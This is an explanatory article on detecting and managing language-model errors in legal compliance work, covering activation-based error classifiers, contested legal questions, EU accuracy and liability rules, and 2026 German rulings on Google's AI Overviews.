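An organization that runs its own model can use the model's internal activations to decide which cases to refer to a person. In *Peeking Inside LLMs* (June 2026), Santra, Datta and Ghosh tested this on two yes-or-no tasks, predicting whether a court in India accepted a bail appeal and judging whether the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights showed a violation. They recorded the activations of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as each produced the first token of its answer, and trained a small classifier on these activations to predict whether the answer was right.

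The system can then withhold or reverse an answer that the classifier rejects. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,517 bail appeals, using activations from the last three layers. The shares are of all cases and were calculated from the published accuracy and coverage.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Withhold rejected answers | 37% | 7% | 57% |
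| Reverse rejected answers | 75% | 25% | 0% |

Withholding raised accuracy among the answers given from 54.84% to 84.52%, but the system answered only 43.44% of cases and withheld 34.14% of the correct answers. Compared with reversing, withholding avoids about 18 wrong answers per 100 cases and gives up about 38 correct ones, so it is better if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a correct one does good. A court or compliance department would usually accept this loss of correct answers, provided it has enough staff to handle the unanswered cases, which make up more than half of the total.

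These results don't show that the model had an internal representation of its own errors, because the classifier may have learned to predict case outcomes from the model's representation of the facts. It trained on several thousand decided cases, and on a yes-or-no question, predicting whether an answer is wrong amounts to predicting the right answer. The model alone did little better than chance on the bail cases, which were almost evenly split between acceptances and rejections. On the human rights cases, a program that always answered "violation" would have been right 66% of the time, better than any of the three models without the classifier.

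The method's results also depended heavily on the model and the choice of layers. With activations from Qwen2.5 7B's middle layers, accuracy on the bail appeals rose only from 59% to 60%. With the same layers, the system withheld 57% of the correct answers on the human rights cases. An organization would need a large set of decided cases from its own field to find out which layers work, and no such cases exist for a new regulation.

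A predicted outcome is also not a compliance decision, because the company in the breach example has to show which conditions it considered and why it judged a risk to be unlikely or not. The classifier's score is more useful for deciding which cases a person should examine first.

### When a question has no single correct answer

All these methods assume that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which Mik argues is impossible for many legal questions. Whether a case exists and when the court decided it are matters of fact, but two eminent judges can apply the same law to the same problem and reach different conclusions, because statutes leave room for interpretation and sources conflict. Without an agreed answer, an automatic detector has nothing to check a statement against, and a repair program has no correct version to replace it with. For such questions, Mik proposes asking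 whether an answer is legally feasible, meaning that it stays within the range of approaches the law allows.

The reader's legal expertise then matters more. An experienced lawyer will notice an argument that no court would accept, but a person without legal training is likely to accept anything plausible in fluent legal language. Mik wrote about models from 2023 and early 2024, which often invented cases, and that part of the paper is dated. The paper's point about contested questions still holds because it depends on the law, not on the model.

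But it doesn't follow that a system can verify nothing about a contested question. Most of the work in the breach example concerns matters that have a definite answer, and only the risk judgment is really open. Even there, a system can check that

- the cited texts exist and were in force on the relevant date
- each quotation is accurate and each fact has a document behind it
- the draft addresses every condition, including the exceptions
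- the draft includes authorities on the other side
- the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions.

A conclusion that fails any of these checks needs more work, whichever side it supports. A regulator or court may still reject a conclusion that passes them all, so the system should present it as an argument.

Disagreement between sampled answers is also a weaker sign that the model lacks the relevant knowledge when the question is about legal compliance. Mik notes that several conflicting answers to a contested question may be legally viable, so the disagreement may reflect the law. Unanimous answers can be more misleading than conflicting ones if the model has learned one side's view and never mentions the other.

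Mik warns that a model's explanation of its answer is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached that answer. The log should therefore contain the evidence and the reviewer's own reasons as well as the model's explanation.

### Who answers for errors

If the company in the example fails to notify the regulator because a model gave it the wrong deadline, the company is responsible. Article 33 of the GDPR places the duty to notify on the controller, and breaching it can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The company may be able to recover some of its losses from the software vendor, depending on their contract.

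The GDPR also imposes a general duty of accuracy. Controllers must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, and people can demand corrections. This duty would apply if the compliance log wrongly named an employee as the sender of the spreadsheet. The duty doesn't set a maximum error rate, and it doesn't cover false statements about the law or companies.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating hallucination directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers to declare that level in the instructions for use. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and education, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A tool that helps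 a company decide whether to report a data breach probably isn't on the high-risk list, so its buyer would have to ask for accuracy figures even after these duties apply.

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible when a model makes a false statement about a third party. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Two affiliated publishing companies had sued because, when someone searched for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam", Google's overview confirmed the suspicion and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The overview had confused the publishers with unrelated companies.

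Google argued that users could see from the links that the information came from other websites, and knew that they had to check it. The court rejected this argument because the overview contained claims that none of the linked pages made, and the first source cited for them didn't mention the publishers at all. The court also held that readers' ability to disprove a statement by further research does not normally free its author from liability. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

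The court's reasoning is consistent with the technical evidence on citations. The judges thought Google could feasibly compare an overview with its source pages, which is the sentence-level check described in the section on retrieval. In this case, the overview should have failed that check at the first source.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the false statements ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Search engines in Germany normally have to act only after they learn of an obvious violation on someone else's page. The Munich court treated the overview as Google's own statement, so this protection did not apply. The court did not decide whether a duty to check might begin only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained, first by email and then through Google's online form. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still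 produced a similar overview.

The decision is an interim injunction with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and it did not award damages. According to Security Management, Google said it would appeal and stressed that the ruling was not final. The ruling concerns harm to the reputation of companies named in an answer, so a user who loses money by following a chatbot's wrong legal advice would need a different claim.

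Four days later, on June 1, a regional court in Berlin took a different view. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results (case 52 O 62/26 eV). The judges reasoned that users understand these results as summaries of other websites and that the operator merely provides the technical framework. The two decisions don't directly contradict each other because the claims were different, but a model that presented either court's view as settled German law would mislead its user.

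Grünecker finds the Berlin approach more realistic but thinks what the Munich court expects of a provider after a complaint may matter most in practice. Once someone objects, the provider may have to check whether its sources support the statement, even if the error isn't obvious. For that, it needs a record of what the user saw and which pages the model used, because the same search can produce a different answer later, as happened with the publishers' two searches, six days apart.
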